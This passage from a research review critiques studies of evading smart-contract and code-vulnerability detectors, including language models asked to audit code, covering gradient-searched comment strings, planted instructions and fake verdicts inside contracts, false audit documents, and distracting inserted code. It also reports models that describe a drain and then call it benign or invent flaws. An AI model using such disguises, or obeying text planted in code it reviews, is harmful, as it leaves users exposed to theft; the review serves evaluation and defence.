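*SEASONED* (2025), which introduces a detector of the same name, probably contains the fullest published test of this kind on a detector of attack contracts. The detector turns bytecode into a graph whose nodes are simplified instructions and whose edges represent jumps, values passed between instructions, and operations on the same memory or storage slot. A graph neural network gives each edge a weight, and the high-weight edges form a subgraph that should contain the core of the attack. The detector classifies the contract using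 summaries of both this subgraph and the whole graph, so harmless code around the attack should have less influence.

The dataset contains 359 attack contracts from thefts between June 2016 and January 2025, and 1,196 benign contracts. In ten-fold cross-validation, the detector had 99.76% recall, missing about one attack contract, and 100% precision. Recall was 96.23% for *LookAhead*, 92.86% for the detector Skyeye, and 59.40% for a classifier from the monitoring service Forta.

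The robustness tests leave out those three rivals and compare SEASONED with four standard graph networks trained on the same graphs. One of the four, RGCN, uses the same type of network as SEASONED but doesn't pick out an attack subgraph. The table gives recall in percent, rounded:

| Change | GCN | GAT | GIN | RGCN | SEASONED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 89 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Add 50% more nodes, 5 links each | 86 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 99 |
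| Add 50% more nodes, 10 links each | 83 | 92 | 87 | 91 | 99 |
| Add 100% more nodes, 5 links each | 85 | 90 | 86 | 94 | 99 |
| Add 100% more nodes, 10 links each | 78 | 87 | 83 | 87 | 99 |
| PRBCD, 1% of edges | 43 | 56 | 49 | 57 | 89 |
| PRBCD, 3% of edges | 24 | 37 | 40 | 31 | 54 |
| PRBCD, 5% of edges | 17 | 25 | 24 | 26 | 51 |
| Flip 30% of training labels | 81 | 89 | 85 | 93 | 94 |
| Flip 50% of training labels | 50 | 53 | 48 | 67 | 76 |
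| Flip 70% of training labels | 14 | 18 | 12 | 20 | 41 |

The node insertions simulate an attacker who pads a contract with irrelevant code, but they are random and do not depend on the detector's output. SEASONED's recall of 99% is therefore good evidence that it withstands random padding, but weak evidence that it would withstand an adaptive attacker. GAT's recall rose after the smaller insertions, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

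PRBCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) searches for an evading edit by using the model's gradients to choose which edges to add or remove, within a fixed limit. When the limit was 5% of the edges, SEASONED's recall fell to 51%, an evasion rate of about 49%.

Doubling the number of nodes is a far larger change than altering 5% of the edges. The graph of one published attack demonstration had 1,602 nodes, so the heaviest random insertion would add about 16,000 edges and would probably still not hide the attack. This suggests that the choice of changes matters much more than their number. The comparison isn't quite fair, because PRBCD can remove edges, whereas random insertion only adds them. Changing 5% of the edges at random would be a suitable control.

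PRBCD may also have been a weak attack on SEASONED in particular. The detector uses random numbers and a cut-off to decide which edges belong to the attack subgraph, and a hard cut-off provides little gradient information to guide the search. *SEASONED* uses the attack's published settings and doesn't describe adapting it to this step. When the researchers removed the training component that makes the subgraph's summary independent of the whole graph's, recall under the 5% attack dropped from 51% to 20%. This component may make the detector more robust, or it may only make the search harder. A tester could investigate by running the search on RGCN and then running SEASONED on the altered graphs. If these graphs evade SEASONED more often than those from the direct search, the direct search was too weak.

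Another problem is that no one built contracts from the altered graphs. An inserted node with ten random links usually won't correspond to any instruction, and removing an edge could leave a payment without its amount. The 49% is therefore a feature-space result. The rate for working contracts could be lower or higher, partly because a real edit isn't limited to 5% of the edges.

*SEASONED* explains that the researchers couldn't tell how source edits would change the graphs because the attack contracts' source code was unavailable. However, they compiled one public demonstration of an attack on Harvest Finance for a case study. Editing and recompiling a few dozen such demonstrations would give a small problem-space test.

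The label-flipping test corrupts the training data, which the paper presents as a simulation of labelling mistakes, and then tests the resulting detector on unaltered contracts. An attacker normally can't do this to a detector already in use, so these results don't measure evasion. They are also a little hard to interpret, because SEASONED and RGCN kept a precision of 100% at a 70% flipping rate. If that rate applied to both classes, most contracts labelled as attacks would be benign, so perhaps only the attack contracts had their labels flipped.

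A more thorough test should specify whether the attacker can see SEASONED's explanations. With each verdict, the detector returns the subgraph it flags as malicious. This helps investigators, but an attacker could also use it to find which parts of the contract to change, even if the detector hid its score.

### Other contract detectors

No published experiment seems to have used a search to edit working scam contracts until an opcode-based classifier stopped flagging them. Several papers discuss the danger without measuring it. *An Explainable AI Model for the Detecting Malicious Smart Contracts* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.99 for a classifier based on opcode frequencies and notes that adversarial attacks could defeat it. The researchers plan to train a more resistant version on synthetic malicious contracts. However, if their generator produces only plausible opcode counts rather than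 whole contracts, there may be no working contract with those counts.

*Improving the Accuracy of Transaction-Based Ponzi Detection on Ethereum* (2023) criticises opcode-based Ponzi detectors because a scammer can modify the code to change how often each opcode occurs. It proposes using the contract's transaction history, which scammers can't manipulate as freely. This is a reasonable argument for using different features, but it doesn't show how many Ponzi contracts would evade an opcode classifier. Some people may also have invested before the contract has enough transactions for the detector to examine.

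*Adversarial Learning for Robust ML Detection of Malicious Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Abdelaziz) proposes more suitable tests, including a gradient attack with full access, transfer from surrogate models, and a genetic search limited to edits that preserve behaviour. This is a project proposal with no results, so its claim that current detectors "collapse under evasion attacks" still needs evidence.

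Hondi and colleagues cite two papers for an evasion rate of 94–97% in earlier adversarial work. Judging by their titles, those papers are about improving vulnerability detection and finding unusual transactions, so anyone using the figure for contract evasion should first check what it measured.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A tester could retrain the random forest from *PhishingHook*, take the phishing contracts it catches, and compare random edits with a greedy search under the same query budget. The forest runs on the tester's own computer, so queries take almost no time. Most of the work would be simulating a victim for each contract to check that the edited version still steals.

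### Label-only searches on ordinary code

Researchers have done much more of this work on detectors of vulnerabilities in ordinary software, usually written in C or C++. Their results are only indirect evidence about contract detectors, because the languages and flaws are different. These software detectors also read source code, and most attack contracts have no published source code. The experiments most closely match the case where someone submits a contract with a planted flaw for review.

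Unlike *SEASONED*, some of these experiments edit the program itself. *NatGVD* (2025) rewrites vulnerable code in ways that preserve its behaviour but change the graph that a detector builds from it. It reports evasion rates of up to 53.04% on graph networks and related models. This shows that graph-based detectors can fail on real code as well as on altered graphs, though it doesn't validate the similar figure for *SEASONED*.

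In *Shield broken* (2026), Jiang, Huang and colleagues introduce SVulAttack, which is designed for attackers who see only the detector's label. It uses similarity between pieces of code to estimate which statements matter and how confident the model is. A greedy or genetic search then chooses a combination of edits.

With the genetic search, SVulAttack succeeded on 49.0% of the examples against LineVul, a widely used detector. The paper describes this as an improvement of 150.0% over DIP and 240.3% over CODA, two earlier label-only attacks, which implies success rates of about 19.6% for DIP and 14.4% for CODA. A tester who had tried only CODA might have concluded that LineVul withstands about 86% of attacks. The paper also reports tests on several general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

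### Transfer from a surrogate model

In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) studied how well an attack developed on one model works on others. They tested six language models as detectors on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. Of the five types of edit available, one renames a variable, one adds unreachable code, and three add text that the compiler ignores.

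The researchers used a gradient-guided search to find short strings for these edits. For each type of edit, they optimised a single string on ten sample functions and reused it on all the others. In the transfer test, they ran the search on a surrogate with 14 billion parameters and never queried the target during the search. They also ran the search directly on three target models with public weights.

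They call their main measure *complete resistance*, the share of initially detected flaws that the detector still catches under all five edits. The evasion rate for an attacker who can pick the best of the five is 100% minus this figure. The last column below multiplies complete resistance by ordinary recall, which gives an upper bound on robust recall:

| Detector | Search ran on | Recall before | Evasion rate | Recall left |
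|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Surrogate | 31.0% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Target | 31.0% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| CodeAstra | Surrogate | 69.1% | 95.0% | 3.5% |
| CodeAstra | Target | 69.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| StarCoder2 15B | Surrogate | 99.0% | 87.7% | 12.2% |
| StarCoder2 15B | Target | 99.0% | 90.4% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Surrogate | 22.4% | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | Surrogate | 46.0% | 87.0% | 6.0% |
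| GPT-5-mini | Surrogate | 73.6% | 44.0% | 41.2% |

Evaluating each edit type separately can understate how often an attacker who chooses among them succeeds. In the transfer test, four of the five types evaded StarCoder2 at most 4% of the time, but the fifth did so 86.8% of the time. The average over the five is about 19%, while an attacker who can choose among them succeeds 87.7% of the time.

The search made a large difference. An optimised string in a comment evaded detection 91.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% for random text of the same length in the same position. Random renaming evaded detection 7–30% of the time, depending on the model. A cruder attack, placing a fake verdict in a comment, succeeded 55–99% of the time. Sun and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model because it targets the way the model formats its answer, but a real attacker would have no reason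 to avoid it.

More access didn't always help attackers. Searching directly on CodeAstra raised the evasion rate for renaming from 4.7% to 85.4% but lowered it for one type of ignored text from 42.6% to 16.6%. The direct search evidently failed on that text, perhaps because it got stuck, so testers should add transferred strings to the full-access attack before calculating its evasion rate.

GPT-5-mini's better result also needs careful interpretation. When the researchers tried renaming strings from a stronger surrogate, the evasion rate for that edit rose only from 10.6% to 13.4%, which they take as a sign that the model is more robust. It may be, but they didn't run a search guided by GPT-5-mini's own answers, which any customer could do. The version they tested dates from August 2025, so newer models need separate tests.

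False alarms make some of these detectors look better than they are. GPT-5-mini flagged 54% of harmless functions and CodeAstra flagged 70%. CodeAstra flagged harmless code about as often as vulnerable code, so it had little ability to tell the two apart even before the attack.

Sun and colleagues also tested the edits on 500 harmless functions. Every function that a model had judged benign before an edit was still judged benign afterwards, which they interpret as evidence that the edits don't change verdicts indiscriminately. But an edit that pushed every verdict towards "benign" would give the same result. The harmless functions that the models wrongly flagged are more informative. If the edits also clear most of those, they probably reduce the model's general tendency to flag code rather than its recognition of a flaw.

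The researchers checked the syntax of all 5,000 functions and tried to compile 1,434 of them. About 9% of the renamed functions in that subset failed to compile, and the researchers counted these as failed attacks. They didn't run the programs, though edits to comments and unreachable code are unlikely to remove a flaw.

Only part of this attack would carry over to smart contracts. Solidity has comments, variable names and unreachable code, but not the preprocessor instructions that two of the five edits use. A detector that takes bytecode as input would also not receive comments or local names.

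### Language models that write the edits

Writing valid edits used to require a programmer or a specialised tool. *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive language model. The system finds places in a C or C++ function where one of 19 rewriting rules applies, picks a rule at random and prompts the model to apply it. The system has access only to the detector's output. If the detector still flags the edited function, the system tries again, for up to four rounds of edits.

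Across six detectors and two datasets, the attack succeeded 51.18% of the time on average. Four earlier attacks that mostly rename variables or insert code averaged between 11% and 17%. GPT-4o-mini's success rate was 33.94% when asked to rewrite the code without any rules, and 30.21% when also told to evade a detector. The rules therefore seem to have helped much more than stating the goal did.

On one dataset, AdvCodeGen's evasion rate against GraphCodeBERT was only 14.37%, which made this detector look far more robust than the others. But ALERT, an older renaming attack, reached 52.07% on the same detector and data, and one of AdvCodeGen's own renaming rules reached 59.43% in a separate test of single edits. Almost any function contains something to rename, so a search that could choose its rules should have done much better than 14%. AdvCodeGen picks rules at random and seems to have spent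 most of its attempts on edits that rarely work against this detector.

The datasets have no unit tests, so Jung and colleagues checked the rewriting on 160 other programs that do. All 160 passed after one round of rewriting, and 149 passed after four. This is useful evidence about the rewriting in general, but it doesn't show whether the vulnerable functions kept their flaws. At least one rule, as written, can change what a program does. It replaces an if statement, which in C treats any non-zero number as true, with a switch statement that recognises only the number 1. Some of the reported evasions may therefore be functions whose behaviour changed.

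AdvCodeGen reduces the human labour in an attack, which may matter more for contracts than the number of queries. Sun and colleagues' search needed access to the model's weights and, on a 32-billion-parameter model, about 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor for each type of edit. AdvCodeGen needs neither. A coding agent, which is a language model that can run tools and respond to the results, could in principle also compile each contract, replay the theft on a private fork and repair edits that fail. A tester who assumes that every edit takes an hour of expert work would then greatly underestimate how many edits an attacker can try. The same automation would help testers, who need many valid edits and usually have less money at stake.

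### Adversarial training

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds evading examples with the correct label to the training data. Abdelaziz's proposal states the ideal version as an optimisation problem:

> choose θ to minimise E[ max ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], where the maximum is over permitted changes δ.

Here θ stands for the detector's parameters, f for its score, y for the correct label and ℓ for the penalty for a wrong answer. Training alternates between finding the change that hurts the current detector most and adjusting the detector to withstand it. If the search inside the brackets misses an effective edit, the detector doesn't learn to handle it. Abdelaziz limits δ to small numerical changes that also pass an equivalence check, but many valid edits change a contract's representation a great deal.

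Jung and colleagues retrained three detectors on successful AdvCodeGen examples and tested them on others that they had held back:

| Detector | Accuracy on held-back examples, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 37.21% | 97.73% |
| CodeT5 | 30.23% | 81.40% |
| UnixCoder | 34.09% | 86.36% |

The test sets contained only about 43 examples each. The starting accuracy figures are also puzzling, since a detector should score 0% on examples that have already fooled it. The researchers don't report rerunning AdvCodeGen on the new detectors, so the evasion rate after retraining is unknown.

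Sun and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of all five edits, then repeated the attack by searching for new strings on the retrained model. The evasion rate fell from 42.0% to 0.2% for edits that put text in comments, but rose from 43.5% to 89.6% for renaming. Reporting only the comment edits would have made the defence look almost perfect. Complete resistance improved from 0.13% to 3.88%, while ordinary recall fell from 31.0% to 24.7%. Multiplying complete resistance by ordinary recall gives a robust recall of at most about 1%, compared with 0.04% before retraining.

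They also tried a defence that needs no retraining. For each function, the detector classified five copies with randomly changed names and took a majority vote. The evasion rate for renaming fell by 8.9 percentage points on Llama, 2.7 on CodeAstra and 1.6 on StarCoder2. The paper doesn't describe a new search against the voting system, so an attacker who knew about the vote might evade detection more often than these figures suggest.

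### Input normalisation

Normalisation converts every program to a standard form before the classifier reads it, for example by deleting comments or replacing all local names with a fixed sequence. Unlike adversarial training, it guarantees that an attacker gains nothing by searching if all their edits disappear at this step.

Sun and colleagues tested a defence that removes comments and preprocessor instructions. It reduced the evasion rate to zero for three of the five edits but had no effect on renaming or adding unreachable code. An attacker who knew about the defence would switch to those two edits, which succeeded 43.5% and 86.7% of the time, respectively, on Llama 3.1 8B when the search ran directly on the model. Standardising names would counter renaming, but unreachable code is harder to counter because no program can identify all of it.

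Removing text also changed the verdicts on unedited code. Llama 3.1 8B detected 1,685 of the vulnerable functions with comments removed, up from 1,552. This increase may not be an improvement, because the model may have started flagging more code of every kind. Developers who add normalisation should therefore retrain the detector on normalised code and measure its false-positive rate again.

Contract detectors can do some normalisation easily, for instance by removing the source hash from the bytecode. Decompiling the code or rebuilding its control-flow graph can remove more differences, but an attacker could then search for edits that make the normaliser fail. The test should therefore include the normaliser.

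## Experiments with language models as contract analysts

A general language model given a contract and asked about its safety replies in prose instead of with a score. A human reader, a keyword search or another model then has to determine the verdict from the reply, and any of these can get it wrong.

The reply can also change from one run to the next, even when the model's temperature is set to 0 so that it always chooses the most probable next word. Alves and Henriques (2026) give two reasons in *Robustez de LLMs na Detecção de Vulnerabilidades em Contratos Inteligentes*, a study from the University of Campinas (Unicamp) in Brazil. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that varies, which changes the rounding, and cloud services process requests in batches whose contents vary. A tiny difference can reverse a near-tie between two words, and everything after that word may then differ.

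A language model's answer can vary between runs, so a test has to estimate how often the model flags each vulnerable contract. If it flags a contract in 80% of runs, a user who asks once misses the vulnerability 20% of the time. If the runs are independent, a user who asks three times and takes any warning seriously misses it only 0.8% of the time, but a false-positive rate of 5% rises to about 14%. Both error rates depend on the number of runs and the rule for combining them, so these are part of the detector.

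Text inside the contract can also influence the verdict, because a language model may treat a message in the code as evidence about the contract or even as an instruction.

### Thirteen contracts and 22 models

*The Deception Delta* is probably the most thorough test of these problems on smart contracts. Schefold gave 22 models from seven providers the raw bytecode of 13 contracts, without source code, tools, transaction history or follow-up questions. Each model assessed each contract five times under each of six prompts, and 8,528 of the 8,580 planned runs produced an analysable response.

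Eleven of the contracts contain a drain, a function or series of functions that lets a privileged party take all the deposits. Two of the eleven are undisguised controls with the same drain. One has descriptive names and messages, and the other has generic ones. The other nine disguise the drain:

- Two contain misleading text, such as false assurances of safety.
- Two contain instructions addressed to the model.
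- Five use structural disguise, which arranges the code so that the theft is hard to follow.

The remaining two contracts are harmless. One is a matched control for a deceptive vault and has the same general design and owner privileges, but no drain.

Models found the drain in 41.0% of responses about the undisguised controls and 21.0% of responses about the deceptive contracts, a gap of 20.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17.2 to 22.8). Structural disguise was the most effective, with a detection rate of 11.1%.

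The wording of the prompt made little difference. The detection rate on the deceptive contracts ranged from 19.4% to 22.6% across the six prompts, and telling models to ignore embedded instructions changed it by at most 1.2 percentage points. Noticing the hidden instructions didn't help much either. Of the 656 responses that missed the drain in the two contracts with hidden instructions, 292 quoted or mentioned the planted text.

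### Whether the contracts steal

All 71 of Schefold's execution tests on a private chain passed, though seven of them cover earlier contracts that are not in the study. For six of the eleven contracts with a drain (the two undisguised controls and four of the deceptive contracts), the tests show deposits moving to the attacker. For another three, they show only that nobody except the owner can call the relevant function. Schefold acknowledges that one of those three can't take money out of a standard token. The two contracts with embedded instructions have no execution tests of their own, but their drain has the same source code as the drain in one of the controls.

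Schefold also confirmed that the bytecode of all 13 contracts contains the expected function selectors. This check catches some compilation problems, but it doesn't show that the functions work.

Some of the deceptive contracts have no test demonstrating a theft, but this matters little for the overall result. On the four that do, the average detection rate was 21.9%, which leaves a gap of about 19 points. The missing tests matter more for the results on individual contracts. The models did worst on a contract with structural disguise, detecting it only 2.3% of the time, and no test shows that this contract steals anything.

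### Turning prose into verdicts

Labeling 8,528 responses by hand would have taken too long, so Schefold used other language models as judges. Each judge received the response, its risk rating from 1 to 5, and a description of what the contract really does. For a contract with a drain, the judge decided whether the response found the drain, missed it, invented a different one, or described the real one but dismissed it as acceptable. For a harmless contract, the judge decided whether the response correctly passed it or raised a false alarm.

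One human expert labelled 50 responses to calibrate the judges. DeepSeek Reasoner, which supplied the main verdicts, matched 35 of the 50 labels (70%). Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.63, where 1 is perfect. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary responses, because the sample was chosen to include many on which the judges disagreed. Another language model applied the same rules to the 50 responses and matched 49 of the labels. This suggests that the rules are clear, but it isn't a substitute for a second expert.

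Gemini Flash matched the expert less often overall but recognised six of the seven responses that dismissed a real drain. Schefold therefore let it change a "missed" verdict to "dismissed", though seven examples are a weak basis for this rule.

The choice of rule has a large effect on the gap. A simple majority vote among the judges gives a gap of 28.0 points, well outside the confidence interval around 20.0. That interval covers variation between runs but not uncertainty about how to score them, so it makes the result look more precise than it is.

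Two checks that don't need a judge support the direction of the result, though the differences are smaller. The share of responses that named the drain's selector fell from 51.9% on the undisguised controls to 40.5% on the deceptive contracts, and the share that gave a risk rating of at least 3 fell from 89.8% to 83.3%.

The ratings also show why a tester needs harmless contracts. An alarm threshold of 3 would catch most of the deceptive contracts, but it would also flag the harmless matched vault in 69.3% of responses, mostly, it seems, because the vault's owner has wide powers. When the judges instead looked for a claim that the vault contained a drain, the false-alarm rate was 6.8%.

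### Describing the theft and calling it benign

One deceptive vault contains false audit documents that describe its drain as an accounting procedure. In one response, the model correctly said that a function sets every depositor's position to zero and sends the whole balance elsewhere. It then cited the audit as a sign of a legitimate project and rated the risk 2 out of 5. Another response described the same mechanism but rated the risk 5.

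Schefold calls the first kind of response *rationalization* and counts it as a detection, on the grounds that the model found the mechanism. That makes sense for studying what models can work out from bytecode. It makes less sense for measuring security, because a user who reads such a response has received reassurance instead of a warning. The last column below removes these responses, using the shares that Schefold reports for each contract:

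| Contracts | Number | Drain described | Drain described and treated as a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised controls | 2 | 41.0% | about 40.5% |
| Misleading text | 2 | 37.7% | about 21.5% |
| Embedded instructions | 2 | 29.3% | about 29.0% |
| Structural disguise | 5 | 11.1% | about 9.8% |
| All deceptive contracts | 9 | 21.0% | about 16.6% |

With the stricter count, the overall gap grows to 23.9 points, and misleading text moves from the least effective disguise to the second most effective.

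Nearly all of that change comes from the vault with the false audit. Models described its drain in 326 of 660 responses but dismissed it in 205 of those, so only 18% of the responses gave a proper warning. Models described the drain in a similar vault without the documents even less often, only 3.5% of the time. The false audit made models more likely to notice the theft, but it also led many of them to excuse it. The number of dismissals is uncertain because 121 of the 205 depend on the rule that lets Gemini Flash overrule the main judge, but that rule doesn't affect the number of proper warnings.

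A prompt with a checklist almost eliminated dismissals of this drain, but 45 of about 110 responses to it described a mechanism that doesn't exist. Each of the other prompts produced between 2 and 9 such responses. Asking for specific findings seems to have produced more of them, both real and invented. Six other models rated 50 responses before being told the correct answer, and they rated dismissals and invented mechanisms as more convincing than plain misses, so a reader may not easily notice either error.

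### How far the result reaches

Detection rates differed greatly between models. Claude Opus found the drain in about 75% of responses about deceptive contracts, Claude Sonnet in about 64%, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning in 51.5% and Grok 4 in 23.9%. Most models stayed below 15%. Some of the weakest found almost nothing even in the undisguised controls, which reduces the average gap between controls and deceptive contracts. Without the seven models that detected less than 2% of the deceptive drains, the gap is 29.0 points.

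Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's detection rate by 20.8 points but made almost no difference to Opus or Sonnet. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), a study of a benchmark for smart contract agents, found that on the related task of exploiting contracts, GPT-5.2 did 8 points better with low reasoning effort than with the highest setting. A test report should therefore give the reasoning setting as well as the model's name.

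Schefold developed the contracts with help from Claude Opus and tested each one on Opus, then designed the next to avoid whatever had let Opus detect the previous one. This was an adaptive attack on Opus, though a fairly short one. For the other 21 models, the results measure transfer, so an attacker who worked directly against one of them would probably do better. Opus scored highest even though the contracts were designed against it, but it was also the strongest model available to Schefold, and the search stopped long before it produced contracts that reliably defeated Opus.

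To check whether the result depended on Opus, Schefold had a Grok model generate two more contracts with drains. Twenty models detected the drains in 44% and 37% of responses. Schefold compares these rates with a range of 4% to 59% for the original deceptive contracts under the same conditions, but almost any result would fall within that range. Both rates are also close to the 41.0% for undisguised controls in the main study, so the new disguises may have had little effect. Testing the controls on the same 20 models with the same prompt would give a fairer comparison.

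The small number of controls is a more serious weakness. Models found the drain 49.8% of the time in the control with descriptive text and 32.1% of the time in the one without it, a difference of 17.7 points, which is nearly as large as the main result. With only the first control, the main result would have been a gap of 28.8 points, and with only the second, 11.1. When Schefold treated the contracts as a sample from a larger population, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11). The study gives good evidence that the nine deceptive contracts were harder than the two controls, but much weaker evidence about deceptive contracts in general.

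### The same contracts as source code

Schefold also gave eight models the source code of eight contracts, six of them with drains. The models found the drain in 235 of 240 responses (97.9%), compared with 100 of 240 (41.7%) when they had been given bytecode. They raised only one false alarm in 40 responses about the harmless matched vault, so they were not flagging every contract.

This is the largest effect in the paper. It suggests that most failures happened because the models struggled to read bytecode, and that they could recognise the theft once they could follow the code. The control without descriptive text supports this explanation, because removing a few readable strings from an otherwise identical drain lowered detection considerably.

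The 97.9% does not measure the recall of source-code review against disguises designed to evade it. Schefold designed the disguises for an analyst who has only bytecode, and an attacker who expected the analyst to have the source would write different ones. The figure also applies only to contracts with published source code.

Decompiling the bytecode or translating it into sentences first might narrow the gap, but Schefold did not test this. The off-the-shelf analysers Slither and Mythril found none of the drains, but they look mainly for mistakes, and these contracts work as their author intended.

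### Removing comments and names

In their study, Alves and Henriques did the opposite of adding a disguise. They took 143 Solidity contracts with 207 labelled flaws from a public collection called SmartBugs Curated, removed comments, replaced names with generic labels, or did both, and asked four open-weight models to list each flaw with its line number. These are the resulting F1 scores, averaged over three runs:

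| Model | Original | Names replaced | Comments removed | Comments removed, lines numbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.757 | 0.684 | 0.004 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.326 | 0.232 | 0.006 | 0.286 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.519 | 0.481 | 0.056 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.632 | 0.441 | 0.010 | 0.338 |

Removing comments cut the scores by 89% to 99.5%. The collection marks its flaws with comments in the code, and Alves and Henriques removed these markers along with all the other comments, so much of the drop may have come from removing the answers. That would also help to explain why the smallest model scored highest on the original files, since copying a marker takes little skill. Removing only the markers would test this explanation.

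The scoring is another problem, because a response counted as correct only if it gave the exact line, and the models often pointed to blank or nearby lines. Adding line numbers to the stripped code recovered about half of the loss on average. Alves and Henriques attribute the other half to the missing textual clues, but they compare numbered code without comments to unnumbered code with comments, so the two effects are hard to separate.

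A cleaner comparison is between two versions with line numbers and generic names, one with comments and one without. Removing the comments reduced F1 by 57% for Llama 3.1, 63% for Llama 3.3, 30% for GPT-OSS and 59% for DeepSeek, though the markers remain a possible reason. Replacing names had a much smaller effect, between 6% and 19%, on numbered code without comments.

### Adding misleading comments

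Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about comments in ordinary software. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one flaw, and added comments claiming that the code was safe. Across eight models, the comments changed detection rates by between −4 and +5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate, for example, went from 95% to 94%.

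The evasion rate can be larger than the net change in detection. With the misleading comments, Llama 3.3 missed 12 flaws that it had caught without them and caught 11 that it had missed. The net change is one point, but an attacker can leave the comments out wherever they don't help, so the 12 losses out of 72 initial detections imply an evasion rate of about 17%. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the smallest model, the same calculation gives 23%, even though its overall detection rate rose. Thornton ran each case only once, so some of these changes are probably random. Repeating the runs on the code without comments would show how many.

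The scoring may also hide the kind of failure that Schefold found. Thornton counted a flaw as detected if the response contained one of a list of keywords. A response such as "no SQL injection risk here, because the gateway checks the input" could pass that test. Thornton argues that any such bias cancels out, because the same keywords apply with and without the misleading comments. But the comments mention the flaws they deny, so a model is more likely to repeat those words when the comments are present. In a manual check of 14 responses to the more elaborate comments, one merely echoed the comment, and the sample was too small to rule the problem out.

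Thornton's comments were also fixed in advance. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) adapted comments to each detector's answers and reported success rates above 90% against four language-model detectors for C and C++. The two studies also differ in the models and code flaws they tested, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat Thornton's result as evidence about adaptive attackers.

Thornton found that removing comments before the review lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%, and advises against it. However, the model's rate was also 89% on code that never had comments, so removing them did no harm relative to that baseline. The best defence in the study gave the model the findings of a conventional analyser and reached 96.9%. Thornton had already confirmed that such analysers could detect every flaw in the set, so this figure would probably be lower on flaws they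 miss. The study included no harmless programs, so the false-positive rate of every defence is unknown.

### Adding distracting code

In *Make a Feint to the East While Attacking in the West*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) present an attack called Flashboom, which leaves the flaw and its comments unchanged and adds other code intended to draw the model's attention away from the flaw. Their main test used 128 flawed Solidity contracts and five open models, which are old by current standards. The most effective insertion for each model made it miss flaws in 17% to 96% of the contracts it had previously flagged, depending on the model.

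The 96% is for CodeLlama, which had initially flagged only about 27 of the 128 contracts, so the figure represents 26 cases. Just renaming functions and variables to sound harmless fooled the same model in 19 of them. The result for Gemma is more persuasive because the model missed 98 of 118 contracts after the chosen insertion, compared with 28 after a random one and 2 after the renaming.

GPT-4o resisted most of the insertions that Li and colleagues had developed on other models, but one succeeded on 55% of the contracts. In a separate case study, GitHub Copilot listed seven problems in a contract, including the real one. After the insertion, it listed ten others but not the real one. A test that checked only whether Copilot reported any problem would have missed this failure. The experiment lacks repaired contracts as controls.

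### What the input explains

Schefold reconciles the bytecode results with Thornton's by pointing out that a reviewer with source code can compare a comment's claim with the program beside it. In bytecode, a readable message may be the easiest thing to interpret, and the code that would contradict it is hard to follow. The jump from 41.7% to 97.9% fits this explanation well, because only the contracts' representation changed. On source, the models found the drain in all 40 responses about the vault with the false audit, although five of those responses understated the risk.

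But access to source can't fully explain the disagreement, because the models in the Flashboom and *ALIBI* experiments had the source and still missed many flaws. Those attacks were adapted to a model and Thornton's comments were not, which probably matters at least as much as access to source. Scoring may account for the rest. The results might have been closer if Thornton had counted dismissals as misses, or if Alves and Henriques had accepted a neighbouring line as correct.

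The type of disguise also matters. Thornton tested only textual disguise, which had a moderate effect on bytecode too, while structural disguise caused most of the drop in performance in Schefold's study. There is therefore no direct contradiction between finding that false comments rarely fool a model that has the source code and finding that complicated code often defeats a model that has only the bytecode.

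An experiment could separate these causes by presenting the same contracts as bytecode, decompiled code and source, with disguises designed for each form. It would use the same scoring rule throughout and include a harmless version of every contract. Schefold's source-code test covers part of this design but doesn't include disguises made for source.

### Later models and agents with tools

The models Schefold tested date from early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced many of them. No one seems to have published a rerun on the later models. A rerun would be fairly cheap, since the original study cost about $626 in fees and Schefold has released the contracts, prompts and scoring scripts. But the contracts are now public and might be in a newer model's training data, so a rerun should also include new contracts.

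*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents, equipped with tools for reading code, tracing transactions and running exploits, on contracts from real thefts. The best agent scored 37.5% on detecting the vulnerability, which suggests that tools alone don't make the task easy. The benchmark measures ordinary detection, so it doesn't show how much a deliberate disguise would lower the score.

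Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and other recent models as agents on C and C++ programs. They wanted to protect software from attackers who use such agents, so an agent's failure counts as a success for the defence. The agent had to produce an input that crashes the program, so its result could be judged without interpreting prose. The researchers rewrote each program using changes developers commonly make, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, then ran its test suite and replayed the original crash to check that the flaw was still there.

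GPT-5.6 Sol found the flaw in 63.3% of runs on the original programs, 49.7% after conventional obfuscation and 36.8% after more natural rewrites. Telling it which rewrite to expect recovered 25.9 percentage points on the obfuscated programs but only 3.5 on the naturally rewritten ones. With four times the budget, it still scored 19.8 points lower on rewritten programs than on the originals.

Part of this drop may come from the choice of tasks. Zhu and colleagues included only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form. If success depends partly on how a program is written, as their results indicate, this choice favours originals that happen to suit the model, and almost any rewrite would lower the average. Selecting tasks that the model solved in rewritten form, and then testing the originals, would show how large this bias is. However, the choice of tasks alone doesn't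 explain why the drop after natural rewrites was nearly twice the drop after obfuscation.

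## Evidence from deployed detectors and live contracts

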